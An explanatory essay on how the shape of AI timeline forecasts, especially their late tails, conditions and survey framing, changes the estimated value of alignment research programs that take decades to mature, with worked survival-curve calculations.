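# How the Shape of AI Timeline Forecasts Changes the Estimated Value of Slow Alignment Research

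## Why a slow program's value depends on the late part of the forecast

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some alignment research programs can deliver a usable method within a year or two. Others, such as the search for a mathematical theory of agents and their goals, may need decades, and the people who fund or join them are betting that very powerful AI will not arrive first. They can estimate the odds of that bet from *AI timelines*, forecasts of when such AI will arrive.

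Forecasters use several thresholds, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and superintelligence. The most useful one for planning is *transformative AI*, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, suggests some markers in *Broad Timelines*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in March 2026. One is AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned. Others are AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord uses transformative AI as his threshold because its arrival would probably disrupt any plan still in progress, which makes it a deadline for alignment research.

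Nobody knows the arrival date, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes it a core assumption that a broad range of dates is plausible. A careful forecaster therefore gives a *timeline distribution*, which spreads probability over the possible dates. Published summaries usually report a few *quantiles*, which are the dates by which the forecast gives a stated chance of arrival. The 50% quantile is the median, and the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles are the quartiles.

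By October 2026, about 1,900 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had forecast when someone would devise, test and announce the first general AI system. Their combined forecast had a lower quartile of March 2028, a median of November 2030 and an upper quartile of October 2036. These dates are about 1.5, 4 and 10 years after autumn 2026. The running example is a forecast with quartiles at these rounded values, although the "first general AI system" is a somewhat different event from transformative AI.

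The *survival curve*, S(t), is the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived t years from now. It starts at 1 and never rises. In the running example, S(1.5) = 0.75, S(4) = 0.50 and S(10) = 0.25. The *tail mass* beyond a given date is the probability of arrival after that date, so S(20) is the tail mass beyond twenty years.

### The basic formula

A program's *maturation time* is the number of years before its results can be used. A *slow program* is one expected to mature after the forecast's median, which is four years in the running example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting field, warns that under the shortest credible timelines many of the preparations it describes may not mature in time. The survival curve quantifies this risk.

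Suppose a program is worth v if it finishes before transformative AI and nothing if it finishes after, and suppose it takes exactly D years. It finishes first whenever AI takes longer than D years, which has probability S(D). Its expected value is therefore

V = v × S(D).

A ten-year program worth 100 units if finished in time has an expected value of 25 units in the running example.

Research leaders rarely know D. Let R stand for an uncertain maturation time, and let f_R(r) be the probability per year that the program matures r years from now. If it matures at r, its chance of having beaten AI is S(r). Weighting each S(r) by the probability of that maturation time and adding up gives

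V = v × ∫ f_R(r) S(r) dr, taken over all r from zero upwards.

A program that is equally likely to take four years or ten keeps 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 37.5% of its payoff. The formula also covers a program that may never succeed, for which the probabilities in f_R add up to less than one.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses the same logic in a more general form, weighing each timeline scenario's probability together with a strategy's impact in that scenario. Here the impact is zero if AI comes first and v otherwise.

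For simplicity, the formula assumes that the speed of research doesn't depend on when AI arrives, although increasingly capable AI may well speed research up. It also treats the payoff as all-or-nothing, although a half-finished program may be worth something.

### From a five-year book to a twenty-year program

Ord uses writing a book as his example of a five-year project. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was too little time left to write another, but he now thinks that argument was weaker than it seemed. Planning a book, getting a contract, writing it, publishing it and waiting for readers to act on it takes about five years, and Ord puts only a 1 in 5 chance on transformative AI within that time. So S(5) = 0.8, and the book keeps 80% of the value he would have calculated if he had ignored AI timelines.

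That discount is mild largely because Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038. In the running example, the median is four years away, so S(5) is at most 0.50 and the same book loses at least half its value.

Half of a forecast's probability lies beyond its median, but the median doesn't determine how that half is spread out. With a median of four years, S(20), the probability beyond twenty years, could be anything from zero to 0.50. Only odd forecasts reach those extremes, but ordinary forecasts with the same median can also give very different values.

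The survival curves S(t) = 2^(−t/4) and S(t) = 4/(4 + t) both have a median of four years. In the first, the chance that AI arrives in the coming year, given that it has not arrived yet, stays at about 16%, while in the second that chance falls the longer AI takes to arrive.

| Years from now | Constant yearly chance | Falling yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 42% | 44% |
| 10 | 18% | 29% |
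| 20 | 3% | 17% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 14% |

For Ord's book the choice between these curves hardly matters. For a twenty-year program it changes the estimated value more than fivefold.

The gap comes from the *hazard*, the rate at which an event happens at a given moment if it hasn't happened already. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, applies the idea to catastrophe, where a hazard of 0.12 over a year gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The same formula works for AI's arrival, and for longer periods the yearly hazards are added together first. The constant curve has a hazard of about 0.17 every year. The falling curve starts at 0.25 and drops to about 0.04 by year twenty, so from then on the probability that AI still hasn't arrived shrinks slowly.

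Real forecasts can behave like the falling curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading proponent of short timelines, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By Ord's account, Kokotajlo's median is 2030, about four years away, but he gives a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. He also gives a 24% chance that it arrives after January 2037, so his S(20) must lie between 10% and 24%. Someone who knew only his median and assumed a constant yearly chance would estimate S(20) at 3%, and would undervalue a twenty-year program by a factor of at least three.

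A program's value also depends on how uncertain its maturation time is. Suppose a program has a 1 in 5 chance of an early breakthrough at four years and otherwise takes 24 years. Its average maturation time is 20 years, but on the constant curve it keeps about 11% of its payoff, against 3% for a program that takes exactly 20. Nearly all of the 11% comes from the breakthrough. Putting an average maturation time into S(D) can therefore give a badly wrong estimate, and the integral is worth computing whenever a program has a real chance of finishing early.

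### Work that more people cannot hurry

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, argued in 2022 that some of the most important work can't be finished sooner by hiring more researchers, which is an obvious response to a low S(20). In his toy model, from *A note about differential technological development*, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that can be done at the same time, so 180 researchers would finish them in five years. The remaining 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and the work within each piece has to be done in sequence.

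The four long pieces can proceed in parallel, but the whole project still takes at least 25 years, whether it employs 200 people or 20,000. Soares concludes that if AGI is 26 years off, work that brings it two years closer prevents the project from finishing in time, even if that work also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible research.

This means that more funding can reduce D in the basic formula to 25 years but no further. At 25 years, the two curves in the table differ about tenfold.

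Soares chose the 25-year figure for illustration and said that his real picture was more complex. He expects long serial steps because, he argues, fields in mathematics and physics have often had to train a generation in a flawed framework before somebody young enough to see past it found a better one. He puts theory that depends on having the right concepts at the serial end of his scale and observing how existing AI systems behave at the other end, since many people can do that at once. A commenter on the post objected that its examples all come from theory, while engineering work can be divided among many people, as rapid technical progress in wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment had not yet become a well-specified engineering problem. Another commenter suggested that biology can also set the limit, since raising a generation of people with enhanced intelligence might take 30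 years however many laboratories join in.

The general point predates the toy model. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) lists "serial depth" among the considerations that affect when such labour is most valuable.

MIRI later discounted slow work for this reason. In January 2024, it wrote that it had become more pessimistic about technical alignment research producing results in time unless policy gave the field longer, and that policy and communications would probably take priority over research (MIRI 2024). Delaying AI raises S(D) even when D cannot be reduced.

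### When unfinished work still counts

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) challenges both simplifications. If AI systems become capable researchers before a slow program is done, they could take it over and finish it quickly, and a partly developed theory would help people direct them. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to pursue. On this view, decades-long work is worth starting even if humans have no hope of completing it.

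People who replied to Nesov partly agreed. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that the handover works only if someone directing AI researchers chooses that line of work. Charbel-Raphaël thought short timelines still reduce the usefulness of long-horizon research, probably by a factor of ten.

A small change to the formula accommodates the disagreement. Let λ be the share of the payoff that survives when AI arrives first. Then

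V = v × [S(D) + λ(1 − S(D))].

With λ at 0.1, in line with Charbel-Raphaël's guess, a twenty-year program keeps about 13% of its payoff on the constant curve and 25% on the falling one, so the fivefold gap shrinks to about twofold. The late part of the forecast still matters, but less, and it would stop mattering if λ were close to 1. Nobody has measured λ. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. The paper adds that nobody has measured their productivity in terms of risk removed. If the speed-up is large, the program finishes sooner when AI arrives sooner, and the integral gives the wrong answer because it assumes that the two dates are independent.

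johnswentworth (2022) raised a broader objection in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, arguing that whether AGI is 10, 30 or 100 years away changes very few decisions. By johnswentworth's estimate, turning the best current alignment idea into a deployed system takes about 18 months, so unless AGI is that close, researchers should be building better foundations anyway. In the same argument, the relevant horizon for recruiting and training people is about five years.

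This works best if foundational research produces useful results along the way. johnswentworth expects it to, and thinks the progress that matters comes from solving subproblems that many approaches share. A program that produces all its value at year 25 doesn't have this advantage. Forecasts have also changed since 2022, when most people who estimated timelines were very confident that nothing would happen within 18 months. The forecast in the running example puts a quarter of its probability within 18 months and at least half within five years, so timelines now matter even by the post's test.

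### The shapes a forecast can take

Since S(20) depends on where the late probability sits, it helps to have names for the common arrangements.

| Shape | How probability is arranged | Where S(20) comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One-peaked (unimodal) | Probability per year rises to a single peak, then falls | The slope on the far side of the peak |
| Two-peaked (bimodal) | One concentration soon, another much later, less in between | Mostly the size and date of the later concentration |
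| Fat right tail | Tail mass shrinks more slowly than exponentially | A long stretch of late years, each with a little probability |

The number of peaks in a forecast doesn't determine whether it has a fat tail. A simple check is how long the tail mass takes to halve. On the constant curve above, it halves every four years, so that tail is exactly exponential. On the falling curve, the first halving takes four years, the second eight and the third sixteen, so that tail is fat.

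Published forecasts commonly have one peak and a long right tail. Ord compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians are far apart, but all three curves have the same general shape, stretched by different amounts.

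## Turning published forecasts into a survival curve

A published forecast usually gives a few dates for an event someone else chose, sometimes under an assumption that is easy to miss. Turning it into S(t) takes five steps: choosing the milestone that is the actual deadline, checking what the forecast is conditional on, resetting the start date to today, converting the quantiles into points on the curve, and separating late arrival from no arrival.

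### Choosing the deadline

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that a timeline can refer to, from the development of an AI system with particular abilities to human extinction. One is a "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. This comes closest to the deadline for alignment research, the last moment when developers could still apply the results. Most published forecasts give dates for a capability instead, so anyone using them has to pick the capability whose arrival is nearest to that moment.

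The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts several AI milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) is roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that using a misaligned SAR to build its own successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. If this is right, an alignment method has to be ready by the time SAR arrives, even if civilisation hasn't changed much by then.

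How much this choice matters depends on the lag between the milestone and the deadline. If the deadline comes L years after the milestone, then

S_deadline(t) = S_milestone(t − L) for t greater than L.

Metaculus has a question on one such lag, the time from a weak form of AGI to superintelligence. The median answer is 28 months, with quartiles of about 8 and 117 months. Suppose a forecast for the earlier event follows the constant-chance curve from the previous section, where S(20) is 3.1%. If the deadline moves 28 months later, S(20) rises to 4.7%, and if it moves 117 months later, S(20) rises to 17%. On the falling-chance curve, the same lags raise S(20) from 17% to 18% and 28%, respectively. So a lag of about two years makes little difference to a slow program if the tail is fat, but a lag of ten years makes a large difference on either curve.

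The date when AI reaches a given capability is a safer deadline than the date when it automates all labour, because misaligned AI could do great damage long before it had taken every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a large survey of AI researchers, reported a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes part of this 69-year gap to economic deployment, which only full automation requires. The wording of a question can also shift answers by 10 to 15 years for a single milestone.

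The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses a milestone that probably also falls after the deadline. In the survey for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The Institute then asked when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. An AI that cost twenty times as much as a human would not meet this definition but could still be dangerous, and the panel may not agree that a system qualifies until some time after it exists.

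The same survey offers a rough check. The institute also asked how important a technology AI will be by 2040, on a scale where level 9 is comparable to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Together, that is a 35% chance of an impact most people would call civilisational, compared with the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the panel's AGI answers. A planner would put S(13) at about 80% using the AGI answers, or S(14) at about 65% using the impact answers.

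### Checking the condition

Forecasters also sometimes condition their forecasts on assumptions that remove much of the tail. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) made explicit that the AI Futures forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The group's November forecast for SAR assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

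These assumptions are reasonable for estimating how close the technology is, but for estimating how long a research program has, they leave out every case in which AI arrives late because governments or companies held it back. The November forecast calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but its dates assume that neither happens. If MIRI relied on those dates, it would leave out the futures it is working towards, in which it hopes policy will give alignment research more time.

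The August wording excludes unintended slowdowns as well as deliberate ones. Ord's essay for Forethought mentions that by 2035 the AI bubble could have burst, or China could have invaded Taiwan, which would cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Either event could slow AI down.

To remove the assumption, let p be the probability of a substantial slowdown. Let S_fast(t) be the published curve and S_slow(t) the curve if the slowdown happens. Then

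S(t) = (1 − p) × S_fast(t) + p × S_slow(t).

Suppose the published curve is the constant one and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that begins at once and delays AI by ten years. If the slowdown happens, AI takes more than 20 years whenever it would otherwise have taken more than 10, which has a probability of 17.7%. So S(20) = 0.7 × 3.1% + 0.3 × 17.7%, or about 7.5%, which is more than twice the published 3.1%.

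If the slowdown lasts twenty years instead, S(20) rises to 32%. Almost all of that comes from the 30% chance of the slowdown, so the technical forecast barely affects it. p is hard to estimate because it is largely a political judgement, but leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero.

The expert panel's dates depend on a different condition, that a majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts' quartiles are 2039, 2050 and 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an unconditional chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The institute's summary gives 2050 as the median, but without the condition the median falls in the late 2050s. The multiplication is approximate because each figure is a median across experts, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

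### Current forecasts

The table lists the main forecasts available in early December 2026. The Metaculus figures date from some time between mid-May and late October.

| Source | Milestone | Date made | Condition | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | First general AI system | May to October 2026 | None | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 |
| Metaculus | First weakly general AI system | May to October 2026 | None | 25% by September 2026, 50% by September 2027, 75% by November 2029 |
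| Ord, for Forethought | Transformative AI | March 2026 | None stated | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Expert panel, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* | AGI, by agreement of the panel | April to May 2026 | AGI before 2100 (80% likely) | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Lifland and colleagues, August | Automated coder | August 2026 | As fast as technically feasible | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030, 90% dates from April 2030 to October 2070 |
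| Lifland and colleagues, November | SAR | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | TED-AI | November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |

The milestones and conditions differ between rows, so a gap between two rows isn't necessarily a disagreement. The three August forecasts can be compared because they are for the same event under the same condition. That event is the arrival of an *automated coder*, AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median and 90% dates were November 2027 and April 2030, Halstead's were January 2029 and January 2050, and Lifland's were January 2030 and October 2070.

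The medians are about two years apart, while the 90% dates are about forty years apart. An automated coder arrives too early to be the deadline for most alignment work, but the spread is surprisingly wide given that the three forecasters share a model and exclude slowdowns.

### Resetting the clock

Every forecast ages. If it is s years old, the dates in it are s years closer, and the probability it gave to those s years has to go somewhere if AI hasn't arrived. The updated curve is

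S_now(t) = S_old(s + t) / S_old(s).

The forecast for the weakly general AI question had a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, a median of September 2027 and an upper quartile of November 2029. Someone using it on the lower-quartile date, with no such system announced, had to drop the first 25% of the probability and divide the rest by 0.75 so that it totalled 100%. The chance of waiting beyond the original median then rose from 50% to 67%, and the chance of waiting beyond the original upper quartile rose from 25% to 33%.

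How a year without transformative AI affects a slow program depends on the shape of the forecast. On the constant curve, S(20) stays at 3.1%, because the risk is the same every year. On the falling curve, S(20) rises from 17% to 20%. Ord's forecast needs only a small adjustment for the time since March. He gave the first three years only a 10% chance, so nine months without transformative AI can't have ruled out more than 10% of his probability, and probably ruled out much less.

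This calculation accounts for the passing of time but not for new evidence, and forecasters received some important evidence in November. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team reviewed data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

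The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The estimate also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

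Lifland and colleagues call the report the biggest single reason for their November revision. They calculate that AI alone is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo had previously put a 50% chance on SAR before 2029, and all the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of that somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the report has no bearing on whether SAR would lead quickly to TED-AI.

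The Metaculus, Ord and expert-panel figures all predate METR's report, so resetting their clocks doesn't bring them fully up to date. A revision may also move the tail much more than the median. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had quartiles of November 2027, July 2032 and December 2041 in a 2025 snapshot. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 forecasters gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Between the 2025 snapshot and the latest one, the lower quartile moved four months later, the median 20 months earlier and the upper quartile more than five years earlier, so anyone following only the median would have missed most of the change that matters for slow research.

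### From quantiles to points on the curve

If a forecast gives a probability q of arrival within t years of today, then S(t) = 1 − q. An 80% interval normally runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, so Ord's interval of 3 to 100 years gives a survival probability of 90% at 3 years and 10% at 100 years.

S(t) never rises, so S(20) must lie between its values at the points on either side of year 20. In the next table, year 0 is late 2026. The table removes the expert panel's condition but leaves the November forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown.

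| Forecast | Points on the survival curve | Limits on S(20) |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | S(1.5) = 0.75, S(4) = 0.50, S(10) = 0.25 | At most 25% |
| Ord | S(2) ≈ 0.90, S(12) ≈ 0.50, S(99) ≈ 0.10 | 10% to 50% |
| Expert panel | S(13) ≈ 0.80, S(24) ≈ 0.60, S(39) ≈ 0.40, S(73) ≈ 0.20 | 60% to 80% |
| Lifland and colleagues, TED-AI | S(1) between 0.35 and 0.65 | At most 65% |

"By 2039" could mean the start or the end of the year. The difference would matter for a two-year program but is negligible for a twenty-year one.

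A twenty-year program keeps at least 60% of its value under the expert panel's forecast and at most 25% under Metaculus's. Some of that gap comes from the panel's demanding definition of AGI, but the published numbers don't show how much. The November forecast, which did the most to change the discussion of timelines, gives the least information about slow programs. Its headline figures stop at the end of 2027, so a twenty-year program could keep anywhere from 0% to 65% of its value, even before allowing for slowdowns.

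### Late or never

The survival curve includes one kind of probability that doesn't help an alignment program. If transformative AI never arrives, it will not have arrived by year 20, so S(20) counts "never" as survival. But the program then finishes with nothing to align. What it needs is for AI to arrive after its results are ready and before the end of time:

P(D < T < ∞) = S(D) − n,

where T is the arrival time of transformative AI and n is the probability that it never arrives. The basic formula becomes V = v × [S(D) − n]. If the maturation time is uncertain, S(r) − n likewise replaces S(r) inside the integral.

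Suppose a forecast has S(4) = 50% and S(20) = 12%, and 5 percentage points of each are the probability that the forecast event never happens. Two programs, one taking four years and one taking twenty, would each be worth 100 units if finished in time. Subtracting the 5 points lowers the expected value of the four-year program from 50 units to 45, and that of the twenty-year program from 12 to 7. The fast program loses 10% of its value and the slow one about 42%, so leaving out the correction favours slow research.

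Leaving n, the probability of "never", in S(t) can also make a tail look fat when it isn't. The late-arrival probability might halve every four years, but the 5 percentage points of "never" don't shrink, so they eventually make up nearly all of S(t). The uncorrected formula would then give a 200-year program about 5% of its payoff, even though its real chance of being useful is close to zero. It is best to subtract n before judging how fast a tail shrinks.

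Forecasters rarely publish n. The expert panel comes fairly close, since its median expert gives a 20% chance that the panel will not have agreed on AGI before 2100. Interpolating between the panel's points for 2039 and 2050 gives an S(20) of about 67%. If the whole 20% is "never", a twenty-year program keeps 47% of its payoff. If the whole 20% is AGI arriving after 2100, the program keeps the full 67%. The true figure is probably in between, and some of the 20% may cover cases where AGI exists but the panel can't agree that it does.

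Metaculus has an open-ended category for arrival after 2199, but no "never" option. That category held 1.4% of the probability in the 2025 snapshot. It matters more when S(20) is small, because 1.4% is less than a tenth of an S(20) of 17% but nearly half of an S(20) of 3%.

Some obstacles that look permanent don't belong in n. If governments banned advanced AI until somebody solved alignment, the arrival date would depend on the research succeeding, and the program could be worth a great deal. The simple formula can't represent this case because it treats the arrival date and the date the research succeeds as independent. Alignment research might also have some value in a world that never gets transformative AI, because it could be useful for weaker AI systems, though that value would presumably be less than v.

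### The running example

The running example, with quartiles at 1.5, 4 and 10 years, is unconditional, so it already includes the chance of slowdowns. For simplicity, the deadline for alignment research is the arrival of the first general AI system, and n is zero. METR's report might well have shortened the underlying Metaculus forecast, but the method would be the same with other quartiles.

Neither curve used so far passes through all three quartiles. The constant curve gives 77% at 1.5 years and 18% at ten, so it leaves too little probability for late arrival. The falling curve gives 73% and 29%, which leaves a little too much. Many other curves match all three quartiles exactly but can still differ at year 20.

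## What the published numbers leave undetermined

The last quartile in the running example falls at year 10, but evaluating a twenty-year program requires knowing the curve at year 20. It helps to work out what the quartiles alone imply before fitting a curve, because any further precision comes from assumptions.

### Limits on the curve after year 10

In the running example, the quartiles show only that S(20) is between zero and 25%, the value of S at year 10. Two forecasters could publish the same three quartiles and still disagree about S(20). One might be sure that AI will arrive by year 11 if it hasn't by year 10, which gives a twenty-year program no chance of finishing before AI arrives. The other might think that if AI takes longer than ten years, it will take at least thirty, which gives the program a 25% chance.

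If we assume the distribution has a single peak, the range narrows for a few years. The peak must come before the median, year 4, because the first 1.5 years hold 25% of the probability, an average of 16.7% a year, and the next 2.5 years hold another 25%, an average of 10% a year. If the peak came at year 4 or later, the average could not fall between those two periods.

After the peak, probability per year can only fall or stay level. Years 4 to 10 hold 25% of the probability, an average of about 4.2% a year. The level at year 10 can't exceed that average, because it is the lowest in the period, and no later year can exceed it either. So S(t) loses at most 4.2 percentage points a year after year 10:

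S(t) ≥ 25% − (t − 10) × 25%/6, for t between 10 and 16.

This puts S(13) at 12.5% or more, but the lower bound falls to zero at year 16. The same assumptions can't support a higher bound, because a forecast that assigns a steady 4.2% a year from year 4 to year 16 and nothing afterwards can have the right quartiles and a single peak.

The ceiling on S(20) stays at 25%, because the probability per year could drop sharply just after year 10 and then stay very low for centuries. If the remaining 25% were spread evenly over a thousand years, S(20) would be 24.75%.

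A stronger assumption does raise the floor at year 20. Suppose that the hazard, or yearly chance of arrival, never rises after the median. S(t) halves between year 4 and year 10, which takes a chance of about 11% a year. If that chance never rises, the next halving must take at least six years, and so must each one after it:

S(t) ≥ 25% × 2^(−(t − 10)/6), for t of 10 or more.

This gives a minimum of about 8% at year 20. The table shows the lowest possible S(t) under each assumption. The highest possible value is 25% for every cell.

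| Years from now | Quartiles only | Single peak | Yearly chance never rises after the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0% | 12.5% | 17.7% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 7.9% |
| 30 | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

Even with the strongest assumption, a twenty-year program that would be worth 100 units if finished in time has an expected value between 8 and 25 units. The constant curve in the first section gave 3 units, which is too low for a forecast with these quartiles.

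These limits also apply when a program's completion time is uncertain, because in each column one curve is lowest at every date after year 10. For example, a program equally likely to take 13 or 20 years keeps at least 6% of its payoff if the forecast has a single peak, and at least 13% if the yearly chance never rises after the median.

The assumption that the yearly chance never rises is consistent with the quartiles, since the average hazard falls from 0.19 in the first period to 0.16 in the second and 0.12 in the third. It is also supported by the fact that a long wait would be evidence that the problem is harder than people thought. But the assumption fails for anyone who expects a temporary constraint on AI, such as an international agreement that lapses after fifteen years. Such a forecast might well have two peaks.

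The calculation also treats the quartiles as exact, and the floor is sensitive to the upper quartile. If it were at year 8 instead of year 10, the floor at year 20 would be 3%. If it were at year 12, the floor would be 12.5%.

Another published point helps only if it is reasonably close to year 20. Metaculus's 2025 snapshot put 1.4% of the probability after 2199. Adding that point to the running example would lower the single-peak ceiling at year 20 only from 25% to about 24%. A 90% date would be more useful, because S(20) would be at most 10% if that date came before year 20 and at least 10% if it came later.

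### How much the tail depends on the question

Forecasters' answers about late dates vary much more than their answers about early ones. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that shows this. The 170 respondents came from four groups: participants in two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the most cited authors in the field. Each gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

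| Chance of arrival | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 59 years | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 153 years | 4.1% |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 396 years | 16.5% |

The standard deviation here measures how much respondents' answers differed. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, so extreme answers could only pull the mean later. This is why the mean 90% date is 108 years after the median. The four groups' median 10% dates were within four years of each other, while their median 90% dates ranged from 2065 to 2093.

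Even the median of 2075 is probably too early as a summary of the responses, because Müller and Bostrom left out everyone who answered "never". Counting those 28 answers as later than any named year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the named years.

Randomised surveys provide stronger evidence that experts' answers are unstable than a wide spread does, because similar people answer different questions. A wide spread could simply mean that experts disagree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Half of them gave a probability for each of several fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The other half gave a number of years for each of three fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). Someone with a settled forecast would describe the same probability curve in either format.

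For machines that outperform humans at every task, the 50% point was 34 years away in the half given fixed years and 17 years away in the half given fixed probabilities.

Earlier surveys had found the same effect. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported it in every prediction question of a 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported that the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines 57% shorter in a 2019 survey. Framing was also the only significant predictor of timeline length in a model that included respondents' demographics. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight.

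The wording of the milestone mattered even more. In the 2023 survey, the forecast dates for machines that beat humans at every task and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. Economic deployment probably doesn't explain the gap, because respondents were told in both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should already be able to do all or nearly all jobs.

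Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction about adoption. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations also came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through those examples may have made automation seem further off.

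*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the median answers before any curve-fitting. These medians show what each version of the question implies for a twenty-year program.

| Milestone | Framing | Median answer | Implied S(20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Fixed probabilities | 50% by year 20 | 50% |
| All tasks | Fixed years | 30% by year 20 | 70% |
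| All occupations | Fixed probabilities | 10% by year 40 | At least 90% |
| All occupations | Fixed years | 2% by year 20 | 98% |

These views date from 2023, and much has happened since, but the important point is how much the answers vary with the wording of the question. Depending on the wording, the program keeps half its value or nearly all of it. The differences are larger at longer horizons. When the survey fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the median answers left a 10% chance that AI would take more than fifty years to master all tasks. When it fixed the years and asked for probabilities, they left a 90% chance that automating all occupations would take that long. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here, instead of saying that experts disagree.

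The way researchers process the answers can also distort the tail. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, using a formula that can match only two of them exactly. Adamczewski found that where the fit was poor, the largest error was always at the 10% or 90% answer rather than the 50% one. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which cut the probability beyond 150 years from 10% to 0.02%. Such errors hardly affected the combined forecast, so they matter mostly to anyone using an individual's curve.

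Averages of late dates can be meaningless. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues say they entered "never" as 100 million years. This did not affect their own results, but it helps explain why the mean date for a 90% chance of automating all occupations is about a million years away in Adamczewski's figures.

### Adjusting a model by judgement

Forecasters who use a detailed model still have to decide how far to trust it, and that decision can greatly change the tail of the forecast. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model, run with Brendan Halstead's estimates, gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

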